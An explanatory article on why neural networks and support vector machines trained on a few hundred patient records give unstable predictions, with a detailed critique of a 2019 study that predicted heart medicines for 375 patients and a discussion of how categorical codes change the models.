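# Unstable results from neural networks and support vector machines trained on small hospital datasets

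## How neural networks and support vector machines learn from patient records

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a patient into an estimate, such as the probability of a disease or a list of suitable medicines. Neural networks and support vector machines are two methods for building such formulas from examples. In both, a program adjusts the formula until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the answers that doctors or tests gave for past patients.

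Hospitals and research groups have used both methods on collections of a few hundred records. With so few examples, the finished formula depends a good deal on which patients happened to be in the collection, and sometimes on which random numbers the program started from. Instability is variation in a model's output for the same patient when the training sample, the random start or another arbitrary choice changes. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, treat every model as one of many that the same method would have produced from other samples of the same size. The more one person's prediction varies across those models, the greater the instability.

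### A patient as a row of numbers

Researchers have tested many methods on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), a public dataset. Its best-known part covers 303 patients from Cleveland. In Data Science Dojo's copy, *Heart Disease Data Set*, one patient's row is 67, 1, 4, 160, 286, 0, 2, 108, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 3, 2.

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 | years |
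| Sex | 1 | male |
| Chest pain type | 4 | asymptomatic |
| Resting blood pressure | 160 | mm Hg, on admission |
| Cholesterol | 286 | mg/dl |
| Fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl | 0 | no |
| Resting electrocardiogram | 2 | probable or definite thickening of the left ventricle |
| Maximum heart rate | 108 | beats per minute, during exercise |
| Angina during exercise | 1 | yes |
| ST depression (an electrocardiogram change) | 1.5 | exercise relative to rest |
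| Slope of the ST segment at peak exercise | 2 | flat |
| Major vessels visible on fluoroscopy | 3 | out of 3 |
| "Thal" | 3 | normal |
| Diagnosis | 2 | heart disease present |

The first thirteen numbers are features, inputs that describe the patient. The last is the label, the answer the model should learn to reproduce. It comes from angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A label of 0 means no major vessel had lost half its diameter, and researchers usually merge the values 1 to 4 into a single answer, "disease present". One feature, "thal", is easy to misread. Data Science Dojo's key defines it as thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, but its other possible values, "fixed defect" and "reversible defect", are findings from a thallium scan of the heart.

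### Training, testing and tuning

A developer normally divides the patients into a training set and a test set. The program adjusts the formula using the training set, and the developer then measures how well the formula performs on the test set, which was not used to adjust it.

Researchers hold some patients back from training to check for overfitting, which means learning coincidences in the training records that do not hold for new patients. The Cleveland data contain many such coincidences. For example, all four patients with a cholesterol reading of exactly 282 had heart disease, and all three with a reading of exactly 250 had none. A flexible formula could fit both patterns and classify all seven patients correctly, but this would not help it classify the next patient with a reading of 282.

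Developers limit overfitting partly through hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of a network or the penalty on errors. They often choose these settings by cross-validation. For each candidate setting, the program splits the training patients into equal parts, for example five, then trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested on once. The program then trains again on all the training patients, using the setting with the best overall score.

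Feature scaling and hyperparameter choices can change a support vector machine's accuracy a lot. *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification* (Hsu, Chang and Lin, 2003) gives an example using a biological dataset of 391 records and 20 features, about the size of many hospital datasets. With default settings, a support vector machine reached 56.5% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. Putting all the features on a common scale raised this to 78.5%, and tuning two hyperparameters raised it to 85.2%.

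The bootstrap gives an idea of how much a model would vary if it had been trained on different patients. The program draws patients at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing, until it has a new sample of the same size. Some patients then appear two or three times and others not at all. Riley and colleagues advise repeating the whole development process on at least 200 such samples. Each original patient then has at least 200 predictions to compare with the original model's.

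### The neural network

The simplest useful neural network has one hidden layer, a set of small calculating units between the features and the output. Each unit multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a curved activation function. For thirteen features the output of hidden unit $j$ is

$$h_j = \tanh(w_{j1}x_1 + w_{j2}x_2 + \dots + w_{j13}x_{13} + b_j)$$

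The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the $k$ hidden units and squeezes it again, this time into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_1h_1 + \dots + v_kh_k + c)}}$$

A threshold turns the probability into an answer. The software library scikit-learn uses 0.5 by default. A network that predicts prescriptions gives a separate probability for each medicine, so it can predict several for one patient.

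The curve in the middle makes the method flexible. Without a hidden layer, the network is logistic regression, the standard statistical formula for risks, as Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues note in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026). With one, it can represent bends and interactions, such as a heart rate that matters only in older patients, but it needs many more weights. A network with thirteen features and ten hidden units has 151 weights and constants, about one for every two patients in the Cleveland data.

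Training means finding weights that make a quantity called the loss small. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss, given in scikit-learn's *Neural network models (supervised)*, is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\alpha}{2n}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ has the disease and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of training patients, $W$ stands for all the weights together, and $\alpha$ is a hyperparameter. A sick patient with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one with a predicted probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The penalty discourages the extreme weights that a network needs to fit individual patients closely.

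The program begins with small random weights. If the weights started out equal, all ten hidden units would receive the same correction at every step and remain identical. The program computes the loss, then uses backpropagation, working backwards from the output layer, to find how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats these steps until the improvement becomes negligible or it reaches a preset number of rounds.

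Each step goes downhill from the current weights, so the end point depends on the start. This would hardly matter if the loss were shaped like a single bowl, but with a hidden layer it has many hollows, and training can settle in one even when a deeper one exists elsewhere. Some end points are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the output. Others are different formulas, which may fit the training patients about equally well and still give a new patient different risks. The scikit-learn guide lists it as a disadvantage of the method that different random starting weights can lead to different accuracy on held-back data. The random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, therefore helps determine a patient's result.

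### The support vector machine

A support vector machine treats each patient as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and searches for a boundary that separates the sick from the healthy. Many boundaries may separate them, so the method picks the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the two groups. A boundary far from the training patients should be less likely to misclassify new ones.

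Write the boundary as $w \cdot x + b = 0$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a threshold, and code the labels as $y_i = 1$ for sick and $y_i = -1$ for healthy. The width of the margin is then $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so a wide margin means short weights. Real patients overlap, and no clean strip exists. Each patient therefore gets a slack, $\xi_i$, which measures how far that patient falls on the wrong side of the margin. The program solves

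$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

A patient outside the strip on the correct side of the boundary has zero slack and adds no penalty. A slack between 0 and 1 means the patient is on the correct side but inside the strip, and a slack above 1 means the patient is misclassified. The hyperparameter $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalized. A high $C$ produces a boundary that bends to fit almost every training patient, while a low $C$ gives a wider margin but allows some errors.

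Straight boundaries suit few diseases, and kernels allow curved ones. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two patients are, and the most common one is the radial kernel:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$$

Two identical patients score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the squared distance between them grows. The effect of $\gamma$ can be shown using only age and maximum heart rate, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the Cleveland patients. The 67-year-old man in the table has a maximum heart rate of 108. Another 67-year-old man in the dataset reached 129, and a 37-year-old man reached 187. With $\gamma = 1$, the first man's similarity is 0.97 to the other 67-year-old and 0.47 to the 37-year-old. With $\gamma = 10$, the scores are 0.77 and 0.0005. As $\gamma$ rises further, the similarity between any two different patients approaches 0, and the machine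 can memorise the training set.

A new patient's result is a weighted vote over the training patients:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x, x_i) + b\right)$$

Only patients on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it have a nonzero $\alpha_i$. These patients are the support vectors that give the method its name. No $\alpha_i$ can exceed $C$, which limits how far any one patient can shift the boundary. The sum inside the brackets is a score, not a probability, so developers who want a risk usually fit a second, small regression model to convert the score into a probability.

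Unlike a neural network, a support vector machine minimises a convex function, so any minimum that training finds is the lowest possible. Burges and Crisp proved in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that all solutions for given data and settings share the same weights $w$. Only the threshold $b$ can vary, and in the usual version with equal penalties this requires, among other things, equally many support vectors in the two classes. In their example, there are two training points, one at 1 and one at −1. When the penalty $C$ is below one half, the threshold can lie anywhere in an interval, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5 when $C = 0.25$. They describe such cases as the exception.

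Retraining a support vector machine on the same patients with the same $C$ and $\gamma$ gives the same boundary, whatever the random seed. This is a limited advantage over the neural network, because a different sample of patients or a different $C$ or $\gamma$ still gives a different boundary. Developers usually choose $C$ and $\gamma$ by cross-validation over a random split. The grid that Hsu and colleagues suggest has 110 combinations, and on a small dataset several may score almost the same, so the choice may depend on the split.

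### The radial basis function network

A radial basis function network is a neural network whose hidden units respond to a patient's distance from a stored centre, rather than to a weighted sum of the features as ordinary units do. Each unit's response falls towards zero as patients become less like its centre. The network is easy to confuse with a support vector machine that uses a radial kernel, because the finished formulas both add up bell-shaped similarity scores around stored points.

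The two methods also choose their centres differently. In *Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers*, Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues (1996) built the network in the classical way, using a clustering procedure to find typical examples of each class, making those the centres, and training the weights by backpropagation. In their support vector machine, the centres were the support vectors, the examples near the boundary, and a single optimisation determined their number, positions and weights.

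They compared the classical network and the support vector machine on handwritten digits from US mail, using ten yes-or-no tasks, one per digit, and 2,007 test images. Over the ten tasks, the classical network made 290 errors and the support vector machine 187. A hybrid that took its centres from the support vector machine and trained its weights by backpropagation made 205, so most of the gain came from the choice of centres. The ranking may not hold for hospital data, because they had about 7,300 training images, far more than the hospital collections offer. The classical network's results also depend more on chance, since the clustering that sets its centres usually starts from random positions.

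### Measuring how good a model is

Suppose a model examines 100 patients, 30 of whom have a disease.

| | Model predicts disease | Model predicts no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Disease absent | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The model correctly flags 20 sick patients and clears 54 healthy ones, so it is right for 74 patients. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 54 out of 70, or 77%. Lowering the threshold for a positive answer raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

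The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. The table has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. If the model predicts a higher risk for the patient with the condition in 1,680 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Random ranking would give about 0.50.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the disease. Halving every predicted risk would ruin that calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

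Models with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a given risk threshold. Yusufujiang and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to 6,087 patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 2%, a low threshold because a missed clot can kill. Logistic regression and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.84, but at that threshold the regression had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 31%, while the network had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 75%. The support vector machine had an AUC of 0.82 and flagged every patient.

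### Inaccuracy and instability

A model can be inaccurate without being unstable. A rule that labels all 100 patients in the table healthy is wrong for 30 of them but gives each patient the same answer every time. Even a good model trained on millions of records would make some errors, because two patients with identical rows can differ in whether they have heart disease.

Two models that are each right for 74 of the 100 patients, perhaps the same network trained from two random seeds, can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 52 patients. They agree on everyone if both are wrong about the same 26 people, and they disagree on 52 if their errors fall on entirely different people. If the errors are independent, the expected number of disagreements is about 38. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how much a patient's prediction depends on which model the hospital happened to keep. It does limit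 the disagreement, since two models that are each right for 95 patients can disagree on at most 10.

That ceiling applies to yes-or-no answers. Predicted risks can shift a lot without crossing a threshold, and the AUC may hardly change. When Riley and colleagues refitted models on samples of 500 heart attack patients, the AUC stayed nearly constant but some individual risks varied widely.

### From the record to the verdict

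A hospital model is built in several steps before a doctor looks at its output. Someone codes symptoms and measurements as numbers, as the Cleveland team did when they wrote 4 for "asymptomatic". Someone decides what counts as the right answer, which may be an angiogram but is often another doctor's recorded diagnosis or prescription. The hospital's records limit how many patients the model can learn from. A developer divides those patients into a training set and a test set, and the test set may hold only a few dozen people. A program draws the model's random start and searches for hyperparameters. Then a clinician reads some of the outputs and gives an acceptability verdict, a judgement of whether a diagnosis or prescription is good enough to use. That clinician usually sees the output of only one model, from one pass through these steps.

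## A hospital study that predicted heart medicines for 375 patients

In *Diagnosis and Medical Prescription of Heart Disease Using FFBP, SVM and RBF*, Alzaharani and Hannan (2019) trained three kinds of model on the records of 375 patients from Sahara Hospital in Aurangabad, India: an ordinary neural network trained by backpropagation, a support vector machine and a radial basis function network. Although the title mentions diagnosis, the models were trained to reproduce the list of medicines that the doctor prescribed.

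The two researchers preferred the radial basis function network and reported the overall result as "upto 90 to 95%". The study is small and loosely reported, and it doesn't support conclusions about hospital models in general. But the researchers printed the coded records of five patients and every medicine list the models produced for them, so a reader can recompute part of the result.

### Four papers from one hospital

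The work began with *Generalized Regression Neural Network and Radial Basis Function for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Hannan, Manza and Ramteke, 2010), which compared two networks on about 300 patients from the same hospital. A generalized regression network stores every training patient and predicts a weighted average of their answers, giving the most weight to the patients most like the new one. The radial basis function network matched the heart specialist's prescriptions more closely.

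That ranking may not hold elsewhere. *A New Generalized Regression Artificial Neural Networks Approach for Diagnosing Heart Disease* (Zebardast, Ghaffari and Masdari, 2013) cites the Aurangabad comparison and applies the method that did worse there to data from Cleveland. The method correctly diagnosed 29 of 30 test patients (96.7%), but the task was easier because each patient needed only a yes-or-no answer.

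In December 2010, *Prediction of heart disease medical prescription using radial basis function*, by Hannan, Mane and colleagues, proposed the radial basis function network as a web tool for trainee doctors, again using about 300 patients. *Expert System for Diagnosis and Appropriate Medical Prescription of Heart Disease*, by Hannan and others, raised the number to 375, all already diagnosed with heart disease. It introduced the split into 250 training and 125 test patients and reported a best result of "upto 97%". The 2019 study kept the same number of patients and the same split, and added the support vector machine.

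All four papers favour the radial basis function network. Their data come from the same hospital and probably from many of the same patients, so the papers are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### What went into the models

Hospital staff recorded the findings during ordinary outpatient sessions. Alzaharani and Hannan sorted them into ten groups and gave each possible finding its own input, which is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not.

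| Group of findings | Inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous illnesses | 18 | hypertension |
| Present symptoms | 29 | chest pain |
| Personal habits | 4 | smoking |
| Physical examination | 25 | fever |
| Heart and circulation | 8 | fast heart rate |
| Breathing | 5 | reduced breath sounds |
| Abdomen | 6 | enlarged liver |
| Nervous system | 5 | restlessness |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | 21 | ST elevation |
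| Blood tests | 24 | anaemia |

These make 145 yes-or-no inputs. Seven more hold the patient's age in binary, so that 55 becomes 0110111. This code is awkward because neighbouring ages can differ in several digits. Another eight hold the patient's serial number in the file, bringing the total to 160. The patient table also gives each person's sex, but the printed code has no input for it.

The serial number contains no information about a new patient's heart, but a flexible model can use it to identify individual training patients, which makes overfitting easier. Eight binary digits can represent only 256 values, so the code as printed could not have given each of the 375 patients a different number.

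The output has one position for each of 52 medicines, with 1 for prescribed and 0 for not prescribed. Alzaharani and Hannan name the first five: alprazolam (a sedative), amlodipine (for blood pressure), aspirin, atenolol (a beta blocker) and atorvastatin (for cholesterol).

The paper does not give the size of its neural network. If the network had 20 hidden units, a modest number, each would need 160 weights and a constant, for a total of 3,220 numbers. Each of the 52 outputs would need 20 weights and a constant, adding 1,092. Training would then have to set 4,312 numbers from 250 patients, or about 17 per patient, compared with about one for every two patients in the ten-unit network for the Cleveland data.

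The count makes the task look somewhat worse than it was, because each patient supplies 52 answers, or 13,000 across the training set. But those answers are far from independent. Medicines 21, 23, 26 and 27 appear together in two of the five printed prescriptions and are absent from the other three. A penalty on large weights would also limit how much the network memorises patients, but Alzaharani and Hannan do not mention using one.

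### Five patients and fifteen lists

The patients shown in the paper, A to E, are the first five in the file. Alzaharani and Hannan do not state whether they belonged to the training set or the test set. If they were training patients, the models had been trained on the right answers, and the scores below overstate how well they predict for new patients. The table gives the doctor's list of medicines for each patient and the medicines that each model left out or added.

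| Patient | Doctor | Backpropagation network | Support vector machine | Radial basis function network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 medicines: 1, 3, 5, 6, 14, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25, 26, 27, 29 and 36 | left out 19, 29, 36; added 16, 28 | left out 14, 19, 36; added 16, 18, 28 | left out 1, 19, 36; added 16, 28 |
| B | 13 medicines: 2, 3, 5, 6, 14, 16, 17, 21, 23, 25, 26, 27 and 28 | left out 2, 16, 17, 21, 23, 26, 27, 28; added 1 | left out 2, 14; added 1, 18, 29 | left out 2; added 1, 11, 22, 24, 36 |
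| C | 5 medicines: 1, 5, 6, 14 and 25 | added 3 | added 3, 11, 21, 22, 23, 24, 26, 27 | added 3, 21 |
| D | 10 medicines: 3, 5, 7, 10, 11, 13, 14, 17, 19 and 30 | left out 7, 10, 11, 13, 17, 19, 30; added 1, 6, 25 | left out 7, 10, 11, 19, 30; added 1, 6, 21, 22, 23, 25, 26, 27, 28 | left out 7, 10, 19; added 1, 6, 21, 25 |
| E | 4 medicines: 3, 14, 15 and 19 | left out 15, 19; added 1, 5, 6, 25 | left out 15, 19; added 1, 2, 5 | left out 19; added 5, 6 |

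The backpropagation network predicted the same six medicines, numbers 1, 3, 5, 6, 14 and 25, for patients B, C, D and E. Patient B, a 58-year-old man with diabetes and chest pain who used tobacco, was given 13 medicines by the doctor. Patient E, a 56-year-old woman with hypertension, was given four. A network that had learned little beyond which medicines are common would produce this pattern. This failure need not involve instability, since a network can return the same poor list every time someone retrains it.

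The support vector machine also predicted the same list for patients A and B. None of the fifteen predicted lists matches the doctor's exactly. All three methods predicted aspirin for patient C, but the doctor did not give it. Medicine 19, which the doctor gave to three of the five patients, is in none of the predicted lists.

### Overlap between lists against accuracy per medicine

Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in the two lists combined. For patient C, the backpropagation network's list and the doctor's list share five medicines and contain six different medicines in total, so the overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. For patient D, the lists share three of thirteen medicines, so the overlap is 0.23.

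Another way to score the same lists is to treat each of the 52 medicines as a separate question and count the right answers. Patient D's list leaves out seven medicines that the doctor prescribed and adds three that the doctor did not, so it has ten mistakes and 42 right answers, or 81%. An empty list for patient D would also have ten mistakes and score 81%.

The five patients give 260 such questions. The doctor prescribed a medicine in only 46 of them, so a model that never prescribes a medicine is right 82% of the time. The table compares the three methods with this baseline and with a rule that gives every patient the six medicines the backpropagation network prescribed most often.

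| | Backpropagation network | Support vector machine | Radial basis function network | Same six for everyone | No medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's medicines included, of 46 | 26 | 34 | 38 | 21 | 0 |
| Medicines the doctor had not prescribed | 11 | 26 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Right answers per medicine | 88% | 85% | 91% | 87% | 82% |

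Scored per medicine, the fixed list beats the support vector machine and comes within about a percentage point of the backpropagation network, even though the list is the same for every patient. The range from worst to best is only nine points because most of the score comes from medicines that almost nobody receives. Jaccard overlap ignores medicines missing from both the predicted and actual prescriptions, so its scores are much more spread out, and the empty prescription scores zero.

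The radial basis function network ranks first on both scores, and the two researchers also ranked it first. In Jaccard overlap, it beats the backpropagation network on patients B, D and E, ties with it on patient A and does worse on patient C. These five patients were picked because they were at the top of the file, and they are too few to establish a ranking for the other 370.

Jaccard overlap is also flawed because it treats all medicines as equally important. An unneeded aspirin lowers the score for patient C's list as much as an unneeded vitamin would, although only the aspirin is likely to make someone bleed. A low overlap doesn't prove that a prescription is wrong, since another competent doctor might have chosen different medicines.

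Alzaharani and Hannan do not explain how they calculated the 90 to 95%. They may have counted right answers per medicine, since the radial basis function network's 91% on that measure falls inside the range. They may equally have reported the share of lists that the doctor approved, or the best figure from several runs, since they describe the result as a maximum. The method matters because a doctor approving 90% of the lists would be a strong result, while 90% right answers per medicine is eight points better than prescribing nothing.

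### Did the order of the inputs matter?

Alzaharani and Hannan did not get what they call an appropriate result with the findings in their original order. The doctor pointed out that doctors prescribe mainly based on the ECG and the blood tests. The researchers therefore moved the ECG from ninth place to first, put the blood tests second and age last, and kept the other fields in order. They credit the new order with a satisfactory result of "upto 97%".

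The advice makes sense for a person reading a chart, who may tire or form an opinion before the last page, but an ordinary neural network takes in all its inputs at once. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum, which is the same in any order as long as each weight moves with its input. So for every network that takes the inputs in the old order, another network takes them in the new order and predicts the same prescription for every patient, with only the numbering of its weights changed.

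Training does not break this symmetry. Backpropagation changes the weight between input $k$ and hidden unit $j$ according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = \sum_i \delta_{ij}\,x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is patient $i$'s value for input $k$, and $\delta_{ij}$ measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the unit's sum for that patient. The position $k$ appears only as a label. If two networks begin with matching weights, one for each order, they receive matching corrections at every step and end up with matching weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights treats all positions alike and makes no difference.

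A program draws the starting weights at random, of course, and will not normally give the two networks a matching start. But it draws every weight from the same distribution, so any start is exactly as likely as its reordered version. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, write the general property as

$$\mathcal{A}(\{g(x_i), y_i\})(g(x)) \stackrel{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(\{x_i, y_i\})(x)$$

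Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $g$ rearranges the inputs, and the $d$ above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The paper lists popular training methods that satisfy this equation for fully connected networks, in which every input feeds every hidden unit. The main condition is that the program draws the first layer's starting weights independently from one distribution. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) uses the same definition, and both papers trace the idea to Ng's 2004 paper, *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*.

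Two runs can still differ even when their results have the same distribution. If the program uses a fixed random seed and assigns starting weights from left to right, moving the ECG to the front gives it different starting weights. The rerun may do better or worse, as it might with a different seed, but there is no reason to expect an improvement.

Reordering the inputs does not have even this small effect on the support vector machine. Its radial kernel uses the squared distance between two patients, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is the number of inputs on which they differ. Patients A and B differ on 14 findings, three digits of age and two digits of the serial number, so their squared distance is 19 whether or not the ECG comes first. With the same penalty and kernel settings, the program therefore reaches the same boundary, apart from rounding errors. The hidden units of a radial basis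 function network also respond to distances, so reordering can affect that network only through the random choice of its centres.

The order of the inputs does matter to some other models, such as convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and combine neighbouring inputs. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, shuffled the pixels of a set of small photographs, using the same shuffle for every image. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from just under 90% to about 57%, while shuffling made no difference to a fully connected network.

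Tabular foundation models, which Alzaharani and Hannan did not use, are a more recent exception. These large networks have already been trained on many other tables, and they read a new dataset's training patients as part of their input. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that the predictions of one such model, TabPFN, change with column order even though its design is meant to prevent this, whereas ordinary supervised methods are either unaffected or vary slightly through randomness. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), accuracy typically differed by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points between the best and worst column orders, depending on the model, and by 8 points on the worst dataset.

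The improvement the researchers saw must therefore have had another cause. They may have dropped the serial number, which they do not mention when they describe the new order. That would have removed eight misleading inputs from the data. They may also have retrained the networks from new random starts, changed a setting or divided the patients differently. The improvement may also be partly a matter of measurement, because they give no figure for the original order to compare with the 97%.

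The figure may be older than the 2019 experiment. The abstract of the earlier paper on 375 patients also gives "upto 97%", and the 2019 abstract repeats that sentence almost word for word, with the figure changed to 90 to 95%. The sentence about reshuffling may also come from the earlier work, before the support vector machine was added to the comparison.

A fair test would have trained the networks in both orders on the same 250 patients, from perhaps 20 random starts for each order, and compared the two sets of scores. If the scores varied as much within each order as between the two, the reshuffling had no effect. The test would also have measured how much a patient's list depends on the random start, which is impossible with a single list per method.

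### Two versions of the doctor's answers

Alzaharani and Hannan give the number of patients as 375 in most places, but they say the table of prescriptions covers 300, the approximate number in the 2010 papers. If only 300 patients had prescriptions on file, they could not have split them into groups of 250 and 125. They probably carried the description over from the earlier work without updating it.

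The prescriptions for two patients also differ between the data table and the comparison with the models. In the data table, the doctor gives patient A medicine 2 (amlodipine) and patient E medicine 5 (atorvastatin). In the comparison, patient A has medicine 1 (alprazolam) and patient E has medicine 3 (aspirin). The 52-digit code printed for patient A matches the data table, so the researchers may have trained the models on one version and scored them against the other. The scores above use the version from the comparison. With the version from the data table, the mean overlap falls from 0.47 to 0.45 for the backpropagation network and from 0.45 to 0.44 for the support vector machine, because both had predicted alprazolam for patient A. It stays at 0.61 for the radial basis function network.

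One doctor, Abdul Jabbar, supervised the data collection and made the final judgement of the medicines that the models proposed. The prescriptions used as the right answers were apparently his own. Jabbar found the radial basis function network's medicines satisfactory and those of the other two methods unsatisfactory, which agrees with the overlap scores for the five printed patients. Alzaharani and Hannan do not report how many lists he approved, what made a list satisfactory, or whether he knew which method had produced it. For patient B, the radial basis function network included 12 of the doctor's 13 medicines, left out amlodipine and added five others. A doctor might approve that list because it includes 12 of the original medicines or reject it because of the five additions.

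## Turning symptoms, codes and measurements into numbers

Developers must turn every symptom, diagnosis and laboratory result in a patient's record into a number before a model can learn from it, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do so. Two developers can train the same method on the same patients with the same random seed and get different predictions for one patient because one developer numbered the diagnoses alphabetically and the other by how common they were. This difference is a form of instability because the numbering is arbitrary, but retraining with new seeds would never reveal it.

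A support vector machine with a radial kernel uses the features only to compute distances between patients, so any coding choice that changes those distances changes the model.

### Three codes for the same diagnosis

Suppose a record gives a patient's previous illness as hypertension, diabetes or tuberculosis. The shortest code is a single column of integers, with 1 for hypertension, 2 for diabetes and 3 for tuberculosis. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) lists this as ordinal or label encoding. One-hot encoding gives each category its own yes/no column, so hypertension becomes (1, 0, 0) and diabetes (0, 1, 0). A third option is to write the integers in binary with one column per digit, so the three illnesses become 01, 10 and 11.

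The three codes imply different distances between patients who are otherwise identical.

| Pair of patients | Integers | Yes/no columns | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension and diabetes | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Diabetes and tuberculosis | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Hypertension and tuberculosis | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Distances between integer codes add up along their order (*Categorical distance correlation under general encodings*, 2026), so diabetes lies exactly halfway between hypertension and tuberculosis, which has no medical basis. With $\gamma = 1$, the radial kernel gives a patient with hypertension a similarity of 0.37 to one with diabetes and 0.02 to one with tuberculosis. If the developer swaps the numbers for diabetes and tuberculosis, the two similarities swap, and so does the influence of those patients on the prediction. Using a yes/no column for each diagnosis gives every pair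 of different diagnoses a similarity of 0.14, regardless of order.

Binary coding distorts the distances between numbers more as the numbers get larger. In seven binary digits, the code that the Sahara researchers used for age, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000. The two ages differ in all seven digits, while 0 and 64 differ in only one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the age columns alone give a newborn and a 64-year-old a similarity of 0.61, but a 63-year-old and a 64-year-old only 0.03. A patient's prediction could therefore change sharply when the patient turns 64. A neural network could in principle recover the age by multiplying the digits by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results, but it would have to learn these seven weights from a few hundred patients, even though the record already contained the age.

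### What yes/no columns cost

Yes/no columns are the usual choice for unordered categories because they impose no order. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (Zhu, Qiu and Fu, 2024) proves that, in any model that begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, yes/no columns can also reproduce the effect of every other code. Suppose a hidden unit puts a weight of 0.4 on the integer code, so that the three illnesses add 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 to its sum. Three yes/no columns with weights 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 add the same amounts. The integer code can't reproduce every set of yes/no weights, because no single weight on the integers can add 0.4 for hypertension, −0.3 for diabetes and 0.9 for tuberculosis. The proof covers ordinary neural networks and support vector machines with a linear kernel (one that draws straight boundaries), but not those with a radial kernel.

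However, the model must learn each column's weight from the patients who have that finding. In *Enhancing Model Generalizability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events in 412 dialysis patients. They used yes/no columns, which expanded their 83 variables to 113. One variable was aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. It was absent in 277 patients, negligible or mild in 22, moderate in 11 and severe in one. That patient had a cardiovascular event, so in these data the column for severe stenosis predicts an event every time, based on one person.

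The column for a rare finding, such as severe stenosis, may also contain only zeros in a bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given patient about 37% of the time, so it misses a finding that occurs in one patient equally often. It misses a finding about 14% of the time if two patients have it and 5% if three do. A linear support vector machine gives a column of zeros a weight of zero. In a neural network, backpropagation scales each correction to the weight by the patient's value in the column, so the weight stays at its random starting value, or shrinks slightly if the developer uses a penalty. When a patient with severe stenosis later arrives, the random seed determines whether the finding raises or lowers the predicted risk.

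### A benchmark of category codes

Zhu and colleagues also tested 14 codes on 28 datasets, most of them not medical, with ten random seeds for each combination. They measured how far each code fell behind the best one for the same dataset and model. They then grouped the datasets by the number of records per category in the feature with the most categories. The table gives the average shortfall, in percent, for a neural network with one hidden layer and a support vector machine with a linear kernel.

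| Code | Neural network, 100 or more records per category | Neural network, fewer than 100 | Support vector machine, 100 or more | Support vector machine, fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no columns | 1.4 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Binary digits | 4.3 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| Integers | 22.7 | 8.0 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| Smoothed average outcome | 9.6 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

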